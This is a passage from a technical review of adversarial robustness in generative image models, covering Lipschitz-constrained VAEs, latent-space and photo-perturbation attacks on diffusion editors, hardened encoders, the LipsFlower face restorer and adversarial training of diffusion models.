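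On MNIST, the constrained VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than an ordinary VAE, and the margins grew as the Lipschitz constants decreased. The latent space attacks perturbed a handwritten 7 so that the VAE would reconstruct it as a 2. The reconstructions came closer to the target as the perturbation grew, but at any given size the attacks were less effective against a VAE with constants of 5 than against an ordinary one.

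As the margin grew, the log-likelihood of the test pictures fell, meaning the reconstructions matched the originals less well. Barrett and colleagues found constants between about 5 and 10 useful. Below 5, reconstruction was too poor, and above 10 the VAEs were about as vulnerable as ordinary ones. Even in the useful range, the product $ab$ runs from 25 to 100, or from about 6 to 25 with the sigmoid counted correctly, so the certificate limits amplification but still allows it.

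The constrained VAEs also spread their latent codes much more widely than ordinary ones. A decoder with limited slope can produce two different pictures only if their codes are far enough apart. Random codes from a standard Gaussian then rarely landed in the regions the decoder had been trained on, which is a problem for generating new pictures. Giving more weight to the training term that keeps the codes close to a Gaussian reduced the spread.

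### Noise as a soft constraint

Training with noise can also make a VAE smoother, without any limit on its weights. Camuto and Willetts (2022), in *Variational Autoencoders*, explain this by splitting the average squared reconstruction error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|g(z)-x\|^2=\|\mathbb{E}\,g(z)-x\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|g(z)-\mathbb{E}\,g(z)\|^2$$

The last term measures how much the reconstruction varies as the encoder draws different noise for the same picture. For a small noise level $\sigma$, it is approximately $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$, where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian and $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. Minimising the reconstruction error therefore also penalises a steep decoder, and more noise strengthens the penalty.

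With more noise, the penalty falls mainly on fine detail in the decoder's response. Camuto and Willetts show this by expanding the decoder in Hermite polynomials, where the degree-$k$ terms have weight $\sigma^{2k}$. For example, if the decoder's output varies as $\sin(\omega z)$, the noise adds an average variance of $\tfrac12(1-e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2})$. For $\omega=3$, raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 1 increases this variance from 0.04 to almost 0.5, its upper limit.

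Adding noise to the training pictures has a similar effect on the encoder. VAE training already penalises large values of $\mu$, and with noisy pictures it also penalises the variation in $\mu$ that the noise causes. If the pictures are noisy, a developer can smooth both networks together by increasing the weight of the term that keeps codes close to a standard Gaussian, which pushes the encoder's standard deviation towards 1.

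None of this gives a certificate. Camuto and Willetts prove that the output of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has variance at most $L^2\sigma^2$ under noise of size $\sigma$. So $L$ is at least the output's standard deviation divided by $\sigma$, but the result gives no upper bound on $L$.

They estimated the Lipschitz constants of small, fully connected VAEs with LipSDP, an optimisation method. The table gives averages over three training runs. Sinc is a one-dimensional wave, and CelebA is a collection of face photographs.

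| Network and data | Noise of 1.0 | Noise of 0.5 | Least noise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, sinc | 2.2 | 5.2 | 17.9 |
| Decoder, CIFAR-10 | 1,790 | 1,910 | 2,730 |
| Decoder, CelebA | 75,000 | 120,000 | 137,000 |
| Encoder, sinc | 13.9 | 24.6 | 29.8 |
| Encoder, CIFAR-10 | 470 | 560 | 850 |
| Encoder, CelebA | 14,000 | 16,000 | 18,000 |

The noise is in the latent code for the decoders and in the training pictures for the encoders. The last column means no noise. More noise lowered the estimate in every row, but much less for images than for the wave. The CelebA decoder's constant fell by 45 per cent but was still 75,000, so its bound is useless as a guarantee.

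Camuto and Willetts then ran maximum damage attacks on 25 CIFAR-10 pictures. At a given attack size, the likelihood of the original picture fell less in VAEs trained with more noise, whether the noise was added to the code or the pictures. Camuto and Willetts acknowledge that the ranges of results for different noise levels overlap. Together, the measurements link more noise with lower Lipschitz constants and less damage, but they do not separate the effect of the lower constants from other effects of the noise.

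The smoothing visibly degrades the reconstructions. In a convolutional VAE trained on CelebA, raising the encoder's standard deviation from 1 to 2 removed more fine and medium detail from the faces and made the reconstructions more alike.

The certificate of Barrett and colleagues takes the decoder's constant $a$ as given and counts encoder noise as extra variation in the output, which weakens the guarantee. This is compatible with the benefit Camuto and Willetts describe, because noise during training can lower $a$ itself.

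### Attacking the latent code directly

An attacker may be able to change the code without touching the picture, for example when one device encodes a picture and sends the code to another for decoding. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (Lu and Chen, 2023) studies this case. The untargeted attack searches within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a code $z_0$ for the code that maximises the mean squared difference between its decoded picture and that of $z_0$. The targeted attack tries to make the output completely black. Both use ten steps of PGD. Lu and Chen describe an attacker who only needs to observe the decoder's output, but PGD requires gradients, so the attacks as they run them are white-box.

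They attacked three kinds of VAE on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA and found all of them vulnerable. They measured the damage with LPIPS and with SSIM, which compares the local structure of two pictures and is higher when they are more alike. On MNIST, a targeted attack with $\varepsilon=1$ turned the digits almost entirely black. For comparison, a user draws random codes from a standard Gaussian, which has a standard deviation of 1 in each of the ten dimensions.

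Their adversarial training adds an extra stage to each training step:

1. Update the encoder and decoder on a batch of pictures in the usual way.
2. Encode the pictures and use PGD to find codes within $\varepsilon=0.05$ whose decoded versions differ most from the originals in SSIM.
3. Update only the decoder, so that it reconstructs the original pictures from these perturbed codes.
4. Repeat the search and the decoder update a set number of times before moving to the next batch.

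Lu and Chen compared VAEs with and without adversarial training under targeted attacks. The adversarially trained VAE kept its reconstructions closer to the originals as measured by LPIPS. As measured by SSIM, it did better than the ordinary VAE against small attacks but worse against large ones, which Lu and Chen attribute to the small perturbations used in training. They plot the quality scores under attack but do not tabulate reconstruction quality for unattacked inputs, so it is unclear whether, or how much, the defence reduces it.

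A training limit of 0.05 is small compared with the noise a VAE may already add. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of ten dimensions, the noise has a typical length of about 0.3. The adversarial search is still useful because random noise seldom points in the decoder's steepest direction, but the search covers only a small neighbourhood of each code.

Lu and Chen also compared VAEs with deterministic autoencoders, which produce a single code per picture without noise. The deterministic autoencoders resisted latent attacks slightly better. Their robustness score, where higher is better, was 0.203 against 0.183 for VAEs on MNIST, but the two were nearly equal on CelebA, at 0.2252 and 0.2243. This seems to conflict with the finding that encoder noise smooths the decoder. Lu and Chen also found that VAEs with a stronger penalty on dependence between the numbers in the code were more vulnerable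 to latent attacks, which is puzzling because earlier studies had found them more robust to perturbed pictures.

Differences in the scale of the codes may explain both. If an engineer halves all the codes and makes the decoder respond twice as strongly, every reconstruction stays the same. The encoder's constant halves, the decoder's doubles, and the product $ab$ is unchanged, so perturbing a picture does as much damage as before. But a latent perturbation of fixed length now does twice as much. Lu and Chen use the same attack sizes for every model and do not adjust them for how widely each model spreads its codes. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how these models would respond to a perturbed picture.

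### The encoder inside an image editor

An attacker can disrupt a latent diffusion editor through its encoder or its denoiser. An encoder attack perturbs the photograph so that its code moves far from the original code, or close to the code of another picture, and the denoiser then works from the wrong code. A denoiser attack perturbs the photograph to maximise the denoiser's error, using gradients backpropagated through the encoder to the pixels.

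Distorted codes seem to matter most when someone fine-tunes a model on perturbed photographs, for instance to imitate a person or a style. In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined nine ways of perturbing pictures and found that all of them moved the codes further than random noise with the same limit of 16/255. The diffusion model could still learn the distorted codes about as well as normal ones, but this meant it learned the wrong picture.

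Attacks on image editing do more damage when they take account of the sampling process. In *DIA*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2025) studied editors that recover a photograph's starting noise by running DDIM backwards. They perturbed the photograph to disrupt either the whole backward run or the reconstruction that follows it. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open latent diffusion model, using 700 pictures and nine combinations of inversion and editing methods. The table shows how well the edits preserved the parts of the picture that should not have changed.

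| Perturbation | Main target | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.4 | 0.091 |
| PhotoGuard | Encoder | 19.7 | 0.262 |
| AdvDM | Denoiser | 19.6 | 0.284 |
| DIA-PT | Backward run | 18.2 | 0.341 |
| DIA-R | Backward run and reconstruction | 16.3 | 0.294 |

All of these perturbations did less damage when the editor used more sampling steps. One would expect the reverse from a product bound, since each extra step adds a factor. Hong and colleagues think smaller steps give the denoiser more chances to repair the disturbance. They also report that their perturbations transfer poorly to other models and work less well when someone cleans the image first.

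*SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked two editors that follow written instructions: InstructPix2Pix and a version of Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). The method runs the first part of an edit, branches into four possible continuations and estimates the final latent of each in a single step. It then adjusts the photograph to push these estimates away from the normal edit, changing no colour value by more than 8/255. An edit counted as disrupted if two vision-language models agreed that it had failed to follow the instruction or looked badly degraded.

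| Editor | PSNR between edits, random perturbation | PSNR between edits, SPIN | Disrupted edits, same instruction | Disrupted edits, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 20.8 | 11.2 | 90% | 85% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 19.8 | 10.9 | 94% | 91% |

PSNR here compares the edit of the original photograph with the edit of the perturbed one, using the same sampling noise, so a lower value means more disruption. On SD3, the perturbed photographs had an average PSNR of 35.4 against the originals. Converting the average PSNRs of the photographs and the edits to root-mean-square changes gives a gain of roughly 16, more than Hotegni and colleagues measured in either of the undefended face-restoration systems described earlier. The attack had white-box access to each editor, and generating a perturbation for SD3 took 16 seconds per picture.

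Newer editors can resist a standard attack without being robust. In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) tried to maximise the training loss of FLUX Kontext, a transformer-based editor, but produced only slight blur and changes in lighting, and the faces remained recognisable. They then designed a perturbation that weakens the model's attention from the image being generated to the supplied photograph. This cut face-recognition accuracy on the edited pictures by more than 70 per cent. The perturbation limit of 0.1 was considerably larger than in SPIN, so the result does not show how FLUX Kontext compares with SD3 under equal conditions.

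### Training an encoder to resist

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, applied adversarial training to the encoder of Stable Diffusion. For each training picture, ten steps of PGD find a perturbation of at most 8/255 that makes the reconstruction as different as possible from the original, in mean squared error and LPIPS. The encoder then learns to make the perturbed picture decode to the unperturbed original. A further penalty keeps the codes of clean pictures close to those of the old encoder:

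$$\|\mu-\mu_{\text{old}}\|_2^2+\|\log\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2_{\text{old}}\|_2^2$$

Without this penalty, the denoiser might receive codes unlike those it was trained on. The decoder's weights stay fixed for the same reason. Training took 5,000 steps on 100,000 pictures, far less than a new autoencoder would need.

The table compares the reconstruction of clean pictures, resized to 256 × 256 pixels. The FID here compares reconstructions with the original pictures.

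| Dataset | Encoder | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Original | 23.68 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 8.79 |
| COCO | Hardened | 24.46 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 7.92 |
| ImageNet | Original | 23.53 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 3.71 |
| ImageNet | Hardened | 24.48 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 3.09 |

Only LPIPS became worse, and only slightly. This loss of quality is much smaller than the one Barrett and colleagues accepted for their certificate, but the table does not show that adversarial training caused the improvements. The original autoencoder had trained partly against a GAN-style discriminator, which rewards realistic detail over pixel accuracy. The hardened encoder trained further without a discriminator and at the test resolution, so ordinary fine-tuning on clean pictures with the same loss might also have raised the PSNR.

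Lee and colleagues also trained a diffusion transformer on ImageNet with each encoder. The FID was 91.54 with the original encoder and 91.27 with the hardened one. Both are very high because training lasted only ten passes through the data. These results show no sign that hardening harms image quality, but a difference might appear only in fully trained generators.

They report that the hardened encoder makes Stable Diffusion more resistant to perturbations designed to disrupt edits, and to Nightshade, which poisons training pictures so that a model learns to draw the wrong thing for a given word. Like other adversarial training, this provides no certificate of robustness. Training searched only for perturbations that maximised reconstruction error, so perturbations aimed at the denoiser or its attention layers may still succeed.

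Peng and colleagues retrained the autoencoder with a different goal. They added small trainable adapters to the encoder and decoder and taught them to reproduce perturbed pictures exactly as they were, including the perturbation:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\|g(E(x_a))-x_a\|_2^2$$

Here $x_a$ is the perturbed picture and $E$ is the encoder. In Briglia and colleagues' terms for diffusion models, Lee and colleagues train for invariance and Peng and colleagues train for equivariance. Invariance is less harmful in this encoder than in a denoiser, because an editor rarely needs changes as small as 8/255, but it could teach the encoder to discard faint texture that belongs in the photograph. Training on perturbed pictures moved their codes closer to those of the clean originals and made the perturbations much less effective against fine-tuning.

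### Photo owners and hardened editors

PhotoGuard, AdvDM, DIA, SPIN and DeContext are meant to help photo owners block unwanted edits or imitation, and a hardened editor would defeat them. Lee and colleagues treat perturbations from such tools as attacks, and test their encoder against the protection tools PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze. Peng and colleagues call the perturbations a protection and their own retraining an attack on it.

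A perturbation that stops a stranger from altering someone's portrait works in the same way as one that sabotages a customer's legitimate edit, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could do the latter. Making an image editor more reliable for its users therefore weakens the protection available to the people in the photographs. Owners are also at a disadvantage because they have to choose a perturbation before publishing a picture, while anyone who saves it can wait for an encoder that resists that perturbation.

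## Lipschitz control in a flow model for face restoration

Blind face restoration produces a sharp portrait from a photograph with unknown damage, such as blur, noise, low resolution or compression. Hotegni and colleagues built LipsFlower, a flow model for this task. It limits gain through the architecture of its velocity network and a training penalty.

Damage destroys information, so several faces may fit the same photograph. The restorer has to fill in the missing detail, and a slight change in the photograph can tip it towards a different face. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, prove that some of this instability is unavoidable in deterministic restorers, which always return the same output for the same input. If the damage is impossible to undo exactly, then

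$$L\ \ge\ \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}}-m_2$$

where $L$ is the restorer's Lipschitz constant and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are positive constants. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between two sets of pairs: restored pictures with their damaged versions, and real pictures with theirs. It is small only if the restored faces look real and also fit the photographs. The better a deterministic restorer does both, the steeper it has to be.

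GFPGAN, a GAN-based face restorer, showed the effect. A gradient attack changed the colour values of 1,000 small, noisy photographs by at most 16/255 to make a classifier label the restored faces female. A separate classifier labelled 63.3 per cent of the restored faces female before the attack and 72.2 per cent after it. A network trained only to minimise pixel error, which tends to produce blurrier faces, resisted the same attack, and the share labelled female fell slightly, from 59.1 to 56.9 per cent.

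### Starting from the photograph or conditioning on it

LipsFlower comes in two versions. The photo-start version starts the flow at $y+0.1\epsilon$, where $y$ is the damaged photograph and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. Its velocity network receives only the current state, so the photograph affects the result only through the starting point. The conditioned version starts from pure noise and feeds the photograph into the network at every step. By the bounds derived earlier, both versions need a small Lipschitz constant $\rho$ in the state, and the conditioned version also needs a small constant $\rho_c$ in the photograph.

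A third design, PMRF, has no Lipschitz constraint and serves as a comparison. In *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) first train a network to predict the average of all the faces that could fit the photograph. PMRF then starts a flow from this average plus a little noise.

A one-dimensional example shows why these designs can differ in gain even without constraints. Suppose the true value is standard Gaussian and the damage adds independent standard Gaussian noise to give $y$. An ideal photo-start flow with no extra noise at the start returns $y/\sqrt2$, as does an ideal PMRF. An ideal conditioned flow returns $y/2+\epsilon/\sqrt2$, a random draw from the distribution of true values given $y$. All three outputs have the same distribution as the true values. But with $\epsilon$ held fixed, the conditioned flow has a gain of 0.5, compared with 0.71 for the others,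 because part of its output's variation comes from $\epsilon$. Since its output is random given $y$, the theorem about deterministic restorers does not apply to it.

The conditioned flow's lower gain comes with lower accuracy. Its mean squared error in this example is 1, compared with 0.59 for $y/\sqrt2$. Ohayon and colleagues note that drawing at random from the possible originals always gives twice the minimum achievable error. The minimum here is 0.5.

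### The LipHDiT network

Both versions of LipsFlower use a velocity network called LipHDiT. It is based on the hourglass diffusion transformer (HDiT), which cuts a picture into patches and processes them at several resolutions. LipHDiT uses 4 × 4 pixel patches and three resolutions. At the two finer resolutions, each token attends only to a 7 × 7 window of tokens, while at the coarsest it attends to the whole picture.

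Hotegni and colleagues rescale the weight matrix $W$ of each linear projection to

$$\widehat W=\frac{W}{\max\big(1,\ 1.10\,\hat\sigma(W)\big)}$$

where $\hat\sigma(W)$ is an estimate of the spectral norm from two rounds of power iteration. A matrix with a small enough norm stays as it is. The factor of 1.10 allows for the tendency of power iteration to underestimate the norm. The rescaled norm stays at or below 1 provided that the estimate is no more than about 9 per cent too low. Two rounds cannot guarantee this, so Hotegni and colleagues call the factor a practical margin and not a certificate.

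To limit the slope of its normalisation layers near zero, LipHDiT never divides by less than 0.10:

$$\mathcal N(h)=\frac{h}{\max\big(0.10,\ \sqrt{m+10^{-12}}\big)}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the squared entries of $h$. This function has a slope of at most 10, compared with 1,000 in the earlier RMSNorm example. LipHDiT also applies it to the queries and keys.

Zhou and colleagues normalised the scale and shift that the time label applies to the features, because a learned scale can otherwise grow without limit. LipHDiT omits the shift and computes each scale as $1+0.25\tanh(\cdot)$, which keeps it between 0.75 and 1.25.

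The feed-forward layers of HDiT multiply pairs of features, so their slope grows with the size of the features. LipHDiT takes the smaller feature of each pair instead, which never increases the distance between two inputs. Finally, each block's input $h$ and the output $F(h)$ of its attention or feed-forward branch combine as a weighted average:

$$h^+=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha F(h),\qquad \alpha\le0.10$$

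The network learns $\alpha$, which starts at 0.05. A similar average combines features from the finer levels with those coming back up from the coarser levels. In the conditioned version, separate projections process the state and the photograph, and a learned factor between 0 and 1 scales the photograph's features before they are combined with the state's.

These controls reduce amplification but still permit a good deal of it. If a feed-forward branch begins with a normalisation and a time-dependent scale, and its weight matrices have a norm of exactly 1, its Lipschitz constant can reach $10\times1.25=12.5$. With $\alpha=0.10$, the whole block can then stretch distances by a factor of $0.9+0.1\times12.5=2.15$. LipHDiT's three levels have a total depth of 12, and 12 such blocks in a row would permit a factor of nearly 10,000, even without counting attention. Hotegni and colleagues do not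 calculate a bound for the network, and they state that their controls give no global guarantee.

### The penalty on large gains

The training loss adds a penalty to the usual flow-matching loss $\mathcal L_{\text{FM}}$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{FM}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,g_s-12)^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,g_c-12)^2\big]$$

Here $g_s$ is the velocity's gain when the state is perturbed, and $g_c$ is its gain when the photograph is perturbed. The photo-start version uses only $g_s$. The weight $\lambda$ rises to $10^{-4}$ over the first 20 passes through the data.

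The training algorithm searches for a high-gain perturbation by taking a single gradient step from random noise. Each perturbation of the state is confined to a random rectangle covering 2 to 15 per cent of the picture. Inside the rectangle, 70 per cent of these perturbations have a root-mean-square size of 0.001 to 0.01, 20 per cent have a size of 0.01 to 0.1, and the rest have a size of 0.25. Perturbations of the photograph cover all of it and have a size of 0.005 or 0.01.

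To save computation, Hotegni and colleagues run the search on only two examples per processor in every eighth batch. This covers one training example in 32 for the photo-start version and one in 64 for the conditioned version.

### Measured gains

Hotegni and colleagues trained LipsFlower on 512 × 512 pixel face photographs from FFHQ, which they damaged with blur, shrinking, noise and JPEG compression. They tested it on 3,000 damaged faces from CelebA-Test, a standard benchmark. They ran the SPSA attack separately on each model and photograph, limiting the root-mean-square change to 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. The ordinary conditioned model uses BayesFlow, a software framework for Bayesian inference.

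| Model | Mean gain | Mean of the worst 5% | Maximum gain | LPIPS between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-start, ordinary | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.74 | 0.0158 |
| Photo-start, LipsFlower | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 0.0116 |
| PMRF | 0.47 | 1.46 | 2.91 | 0.0090 |
| Conditioned, ordinary | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.0029 |
| Conditioned, LipsFlower | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.0016 |

The last column compares the output before the attack with the output after it.

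In the photo-start design, LipsFlower had lower gains throughout, but the average improvement was small. For a perturbation of the full permitted size, the mean gains correspond to output changes of about 1.3 brightness levels in the ordinary model and 1.2 in LipsFlower. On the most sensitive face, the change fell from 4.4 levels to 3.0. A second attack, which could change each colour value by at most 0.01, gave similar results, and the maximum gain fell from 1.66 to 1.12.

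In the conditioned results, LipsFlower protected the most sensitive faces but made the average output slightly less stable. It reduced the maximum gain from 0.95 to 0.56 and the perceptual change by 43 per cent, but the mean gain rose from 0.23 to 0.26.

The choice of design affected gain more than the Lipschitz controls did. The ordinary conditioned model had less than half the mean gain of the ordinary photo-start model, and its mean and maximum gain were also lower than those of the photo-start LipsFlower. This agrees with the one-number example. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the two ordinary models had different training setups and the conditioned models used one fixed noise draw for all 3,000 faces.

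### The cost in image quality

The next table compares the models on the same photographs without an attack. Precision is the share of restored faces that resemble real ones, according to a pretrained network. The identity error is the angle between the restored and original faces in the feature space of a face-recognition network, so lower is better.

| Model | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Precision | Identity error |
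|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-start, ordinary | 25.78 | 0.350 | 37.05 | 0.380 | 30.6° |
| Photo-start, LipsFlower | 25.48 | 0.388 | 40.77 | 0.271 | 34.1° |
| PMRF | 25.82 | 0.367 | 35.84 | 0.386 | 31.0° |
| Conditioned, ordinary | 25.73 | 0.330 | 40.24 | 0.344 | 32.0° |
| Conditioned, LipsFlower | 23.41 | 0.508 | 57.04 | 0.145 | 36.1° |

For the photo-start version, PSNR fell by 0.31 dB, which means that the squared error grew by about 7 per cent. The other measures worsened more noticeably, with FID rising from 37.05 to 40.77 and precision falling by more than a quarter. Hotegni and colleagues call the result competitive because two established restorers, GFPGAN and CodeFormer, have higher FIDs of 46.16 and 52.52. But the restored faces also look less like the right person, which matters in a portrait.

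The conditioned version lost far more quality. Its PSNR fell by 2.32 dB, which corresponds to a 71 per cent increase in squared error, and its FID rose from 40.24 to 57.04. Users would give up a lot of quality to lower the maximum gain of a model whose ordinary version was already the more stable of the two.

PMRF's results make it harder to attribute the photo-start result to Lipschitz control. PMRF matched LipsFlower's mean gain of 0.47 and scored better on every quality measure in the table. Its outputs also changed less perceptually under attack. LipsFlower did better only on the most sensitive faces, where its maximum gain was 1.16 against PMRF's 2.91. PMRF's low mean gain may be due to its first network, which minimises squared error. The network that resisted the attack on GFPGAN also learned only to minimise pixel error. Nobody has tested this explanation, and PMRF also has the advantage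 of a second network.

Absolute scores also depend on the settings. Ohayon and colleagues report a PSNR of 26.37 dB and an FID of 37.46 for PMRF on the same benchmark. They used 25 flow steps, while Hotegni and colleagues used 100, and the teams may also have computed the metrics differently.

### Which component helped

Hotegni and colleagues trained the photo-start model with each component alone and with both together. They did not repeat this for the conditioned version.

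| Network | Penalty | Mean gain | Maximum gain | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDiT | No | 0.525 | 1.740 | 25.78 | 0.350 | 37.05 |
| HDiT | Yes | 0.559 | 1.584 | 25.30 | 0.384 | 35.31 |
| LipHDiT | No | 0.486 | 1.309 | 25.47 | 0.379 | 39.91 |
| LipHDiT | Yes | 0.475 | 1.158 | 25.48 | 0.388 | 40.77 |

The architecture alone produced about three quarters of the total reduction in both mean and maximum gain, and about three quarters of the rise in FID. The experiment does not test the individual controls separately, so it is unclear whether the rescaled weights, the floor in the normalisation or the weighted averages produced most of the reduction in gain.

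Used alone, the penalty raised the mean gain from 0.525 to 0.559. It lowered the maximum gain under the main attack but barely changed it under the second, from 1.66 to 1.63. It improved FID but worsened PSNR and LPIPS. When added to LipHDiT, the penalty lowered every measure of gain, though the mean fell by only 0.011. Hotegni and colleagues do not report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

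Some of the architecture's benefit may come from reduced detail, because the constrained network produces less realistic faces, and a restorer that adds less detail has less detail that can change. Ohayon and colleagues found a similar trade-off among existing super-resolution methods, where those with more realistic and consistent outputs tended to have higher gains. A fairer test would compare LipsFlower with an ordinary model of equal FID.

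### Why a threshold of 12 does not explain the gains

The stability bound does little to support the chosen threshold. A velocity field with a Lipschitz constant of 12 could amplify a perturbation by a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 163,000. If $\rho$ and $\rho_c$ are both 12, the conditioned bound is practically the same. Accounting for the sampler's 100 Euler steps lowers the photo-start bound only to $1.12^{100}$, or about 84,000. For the bound to guarantee the measured maximum of 1.16, $\rho$ would have to be below 0.15.

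A mean gain of 0.47 requires a field that pulls neighbouring states together, an effect that the one-sided Lipschitz constant captures and the ordinary one does not. Consider a flow with only one possible target picture $x$. Its ideal velocity is

$$v(z,t)=\frac{x-z}{1-t}$$

The Lipschitz constant of this field is $1/(1-t)$, which passes 12 when the run is about 92 per cent complete and then grows without limit. Yet the field shrinks every perturbation, and all runs end at $x$.

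*Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Stéphanovitch, 2026) proves a more general result for flows that start from Gaussian noise. For a broad class of data distributions, the ordinary Lipschitz constant can grow in proportion to $1/(1-t)$ near the end of the flow, but the one-sided constant limits total growth to a factor that does not depend on the number of pixels. The data must have a reasonably smooth density, so the result may not apply to photographs.

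The penalty in LipsFlower applies equally to steep contraction and steep expansion. Near the end of a run, it may therefore discourage the contraction that removes perturbations. This could be why it raised the mean gain of the ordinary HDiT while lowering the maximum. Hotegni and colleagues do not report the velocity gains of their trained models, which would help to test this explanation. A penalty on the one-sided constant would discourage only expansion.

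### A search with forty queries

The measured gains also depend on how well the attack searched. Each photograph has 786,432 colour values, but in its 40 queries the attack measured the slope along only 20 random directions, one per round. The SPSA attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* averages the slopes along 8,192 random directions per round, for up to 100 rounds. In a separate test of up to 300 rounds on an ImageNet classifier, accuracy fell to 29 per cent with 256 directions per round and to zero with 8,192.

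With so few queries, the attack may have found little more than the gain for random noise. The expected gain of a small perturbation in a random direction is roughly the root mean square of the gains along all the principal directions of the restorer's Jacobian. Suppose a restorer has a gain of 0.4 in every principal direction except one, where the gain is 100. A random perturbation would typically show a gain of 0.42, which would not reveal the dangerous direction.

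Gains below 1 are unsurprising under such an attack, because restorers learn to remove noise. The training photographs contained random noise with a standard deviation of up to 20 brightness levels, eight times the size of the attack. The attack can still reveal severe instability in some models, such as ELIR, which had a mean gain of 12.82, but it is a poor way to rank models that all score below 1.

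Rounding adds further uncertainty to the lowest values. Hotegni and colleagues calculated the metrics from saved pictures, which store brightness in whole levels. The mean gains of 0.23 and 0.26 correspond to output changes of only about 0.6 and 0.7 levels. Rounding errors in the two pictures can produce a difference of around 0.4 levels, so they may account for part of both gains.

Hotegni and colleagues ran no white-box attack, although they had the models' weights. Backpropagating through 100 network evaluations takes a lot of compute, but an attacker can use shortcuts, such as the single-step estimate in Gu and colleagues' attack on image editors. Hotegni and colleagues list stronger perturbations and other restoration tasks as future work. Until someone tries a gradient attack on LipsFlower, its maximum gain of 1.16 is only a lower bound on the worst case.

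## Adversarial training of diffusion models against attacks on sampling

No one has yet tested LipsFlower against a gradient attack. Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) ran such attacks in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* on diffusion models that generate pictures from noise, without a prompt or photograph. They perturbed the sampling state at up to 1,000 steps and compared an ordinary model with one trained on perturbed states. Under attack, the second model, called robust here, produced much better pictures than the ordinary one, but without an attack its pictures were clearly worse.

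The paper is the conference version of the 2025 preprint that distinguished invariance from equivariance. The main FIDs and the results of the first two attacks are the same in both. The conference version adds a third attack and some ImageNet results to the main text.

### Why a fixed noise estimate fails

During training, Briglia and colleagues add the perturbation $\delta$ to the noise $\epsilon$, so the mixing formula becomes

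$$x_t^{\text{adv}}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon+\delta)$$

The clean image is still $x_0$, so a correct noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ has to shift by $\delta$. If the noise estimate stays fixed, the model's estimate of the clean image changes by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta$.

Adversarial training in the style of a classifier would add the penalty $\lambda\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{adv}},t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|_2^2$, which pushes the model towards a fixed estimate. A simple case shows the harm. Suppose the pixels are independent Gaussians with variance $s^2$, the perturbations are random, and the denoiser just multiplies its input by a constant $k$. Without a penalty, the best constant is

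$$k=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\bar\alpha_t s^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

With the invariance penalty, the best $k$ comes from the same formula with $s^2$ replaced by $s^2+w(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$, where $w$ is the weight of the penalty times the mean squared perturbation. This is equivalent to assuming that the images vary more than they do, so the model leaves in some noise as if it were image content. With the weights that Briglia and colleagues chose for their own penalty, the assumed variance for CIFAR-10 would be 0.38 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ and about 18 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, compared with an actual variance of about 0.25.

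Training for invariance also failed on real networks. A CIFAR-10 model trained this way had an FID of 356.9 over 50,000 generated images, compared with 7.2 for ordinary training.

Briglia and colleagues also tested invariance training on artificial butterfly pictures. They reduced a set of butterfly photographs to 25 directions of variation and drew new training pictures from the space these directions define, so they could measure exactly how far each generated picture lay outside that space. When they added noise to 90 per cent of the training pictures, invariance training could not recover the space. Cutting the penalty's weight from 0.3 to 0.03 helped, but the results were still much worse than those of the other methods.

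### The equivariant loss

The replacement penalises any departure from the correct shift:

$$\mathcal L=\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|_2^2+\lambda_t\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{adv}},t)-[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta]\big\|_2^2$$

The first term is the ordinary diffusion loss. The second compares the network's outputs for the perturbed and unperturbed states, an idea taken from TRADES, an adversarial training method for classifiers. Briglia and colleagues considered a simpler loss that trains the network to output $\epsilon+\delta$ at the perturbed state. This teaches the network the right shift but does not link the two outputs, so they expected it to smooth the network less. Wang and colleagues use a similar loss to correct the sampler's own errors, though Briglia and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues do not demonstrate resistance to attacks.

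The second term must not completely dominate training. If the noise estimate shifted by exactly $\delta$ for every possible perturbation, the clean-image estimate would be the same for every state, and the model could produce only one picture. The ordinary loss and a limit on the size of $\delta$ prevent this.

Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a training image, a timestep $t$ and Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mix them into $x_t$.
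2. Draw a random factor $\beta$ between 0.5 and 2 and compute the radius $r(t)$, the largest change allowed in any entry of the noise.
3. Draw a random starting perturbation, with every entry between $-r(t)$ and $r(t)$.
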